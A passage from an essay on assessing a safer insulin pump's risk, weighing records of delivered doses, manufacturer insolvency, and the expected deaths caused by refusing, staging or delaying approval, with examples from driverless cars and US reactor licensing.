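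Good records protect wearers and help investigators. Bloomfield and Rushby count logging among the functions that may be critical to safety, and cite the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose faults were very hard to demonstrate. After the system showed money missing, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices. If an insulin pump's log recorded only the doses that the software commanded, a death from a leaking valve could look like the wearer's mistake. The limiter should keep a separate record of the insulin that actually left the reservoir.

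The company may also no longer exist when the valves reach their ninth year. Before approving the pump, the assessor can require the company to buy insurance that would outlast it and to deposit a copy of the drawings and source code with someone else. Otherwise, even if it is clear who is legally responsible, the wearers may have no one who can pay for a recall or carry one out.

### The cost of refusing a better design

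Refusal leaves people with existing pumps, which on the earlier figures kill about 26 of every 100,000 wearers a year. A new pump that just meets its target would kill about 9. If the unsafe 10% of designs are 100 times worse than the target and kill 877, approving the pump for everyone would lead to about 96 expected deaths a year (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 877), compared with 26 for existing pumps, so refusing it would be better.

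Staged release changes the comparison. If the company starts with 1,000 wearers and the pump is one of the bad ones, somebody will die about every six weeks. Allowing for the chance that the pump is good, the expected number of deaths if the trial runs all year is about 1, compared with 0.26 on existing pumps. If the company switches off every new pump at the first death and returns the wearers to existing ones, the expected number falls to about 0.2. Even the first wearers would then be slightly safer than on their old pumps, ignoring the risks of surgery. If the pump turned out to be good, extending it to 100,000 people would save 17 or 18 lives a year.

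That calculation depends on investigators recognising the first death as an overdose, which is difficult when someone with diabetes dies in their sleep. It also assumes that bad pumps are dangerous from the start. If they become dangerous only in their ninth year, the trial results will still look excellent, which is another reason to limit the pump's approved life to three years.

The public may judge deaths caused by driverless cars much more harshly than deaths caused by human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people already die in traffic there each year. If driverless cars reduced the total to 320, refusing them would mean 2,880 more deaths a year. An assessor should count those deaths even though nobody can name the victims. But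 Diess's concern is practical, because a scandal can remove a safer technology from use. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, though the company's poor response probably contributed.

Delaying a technology that would save lives leads to the same deaths as refusing it, for as long as the delay lasts. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that licensing one US reactor design took about 7 years and cost about $500 million. An executive order now allows 18 months. In more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors, 95% of the exchanges between regulator and applicant involved no issue that blocked approval. Some of those exchanges may still have prevented problems, so the figure doesn't show that 95% were unnecessary.

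Delaying any release of the pump for another year of testing would cause about 16 deaths on average, because there is a 90% chance that the pump is good and would have prevented 17 or 18. The assessor should ask for that year only if the tests are likely enough to expose a bad pump that they would prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. Another year of measuring flow at 37 °C probably wouldn't do that, but a year of ageing valves in real insulin might.
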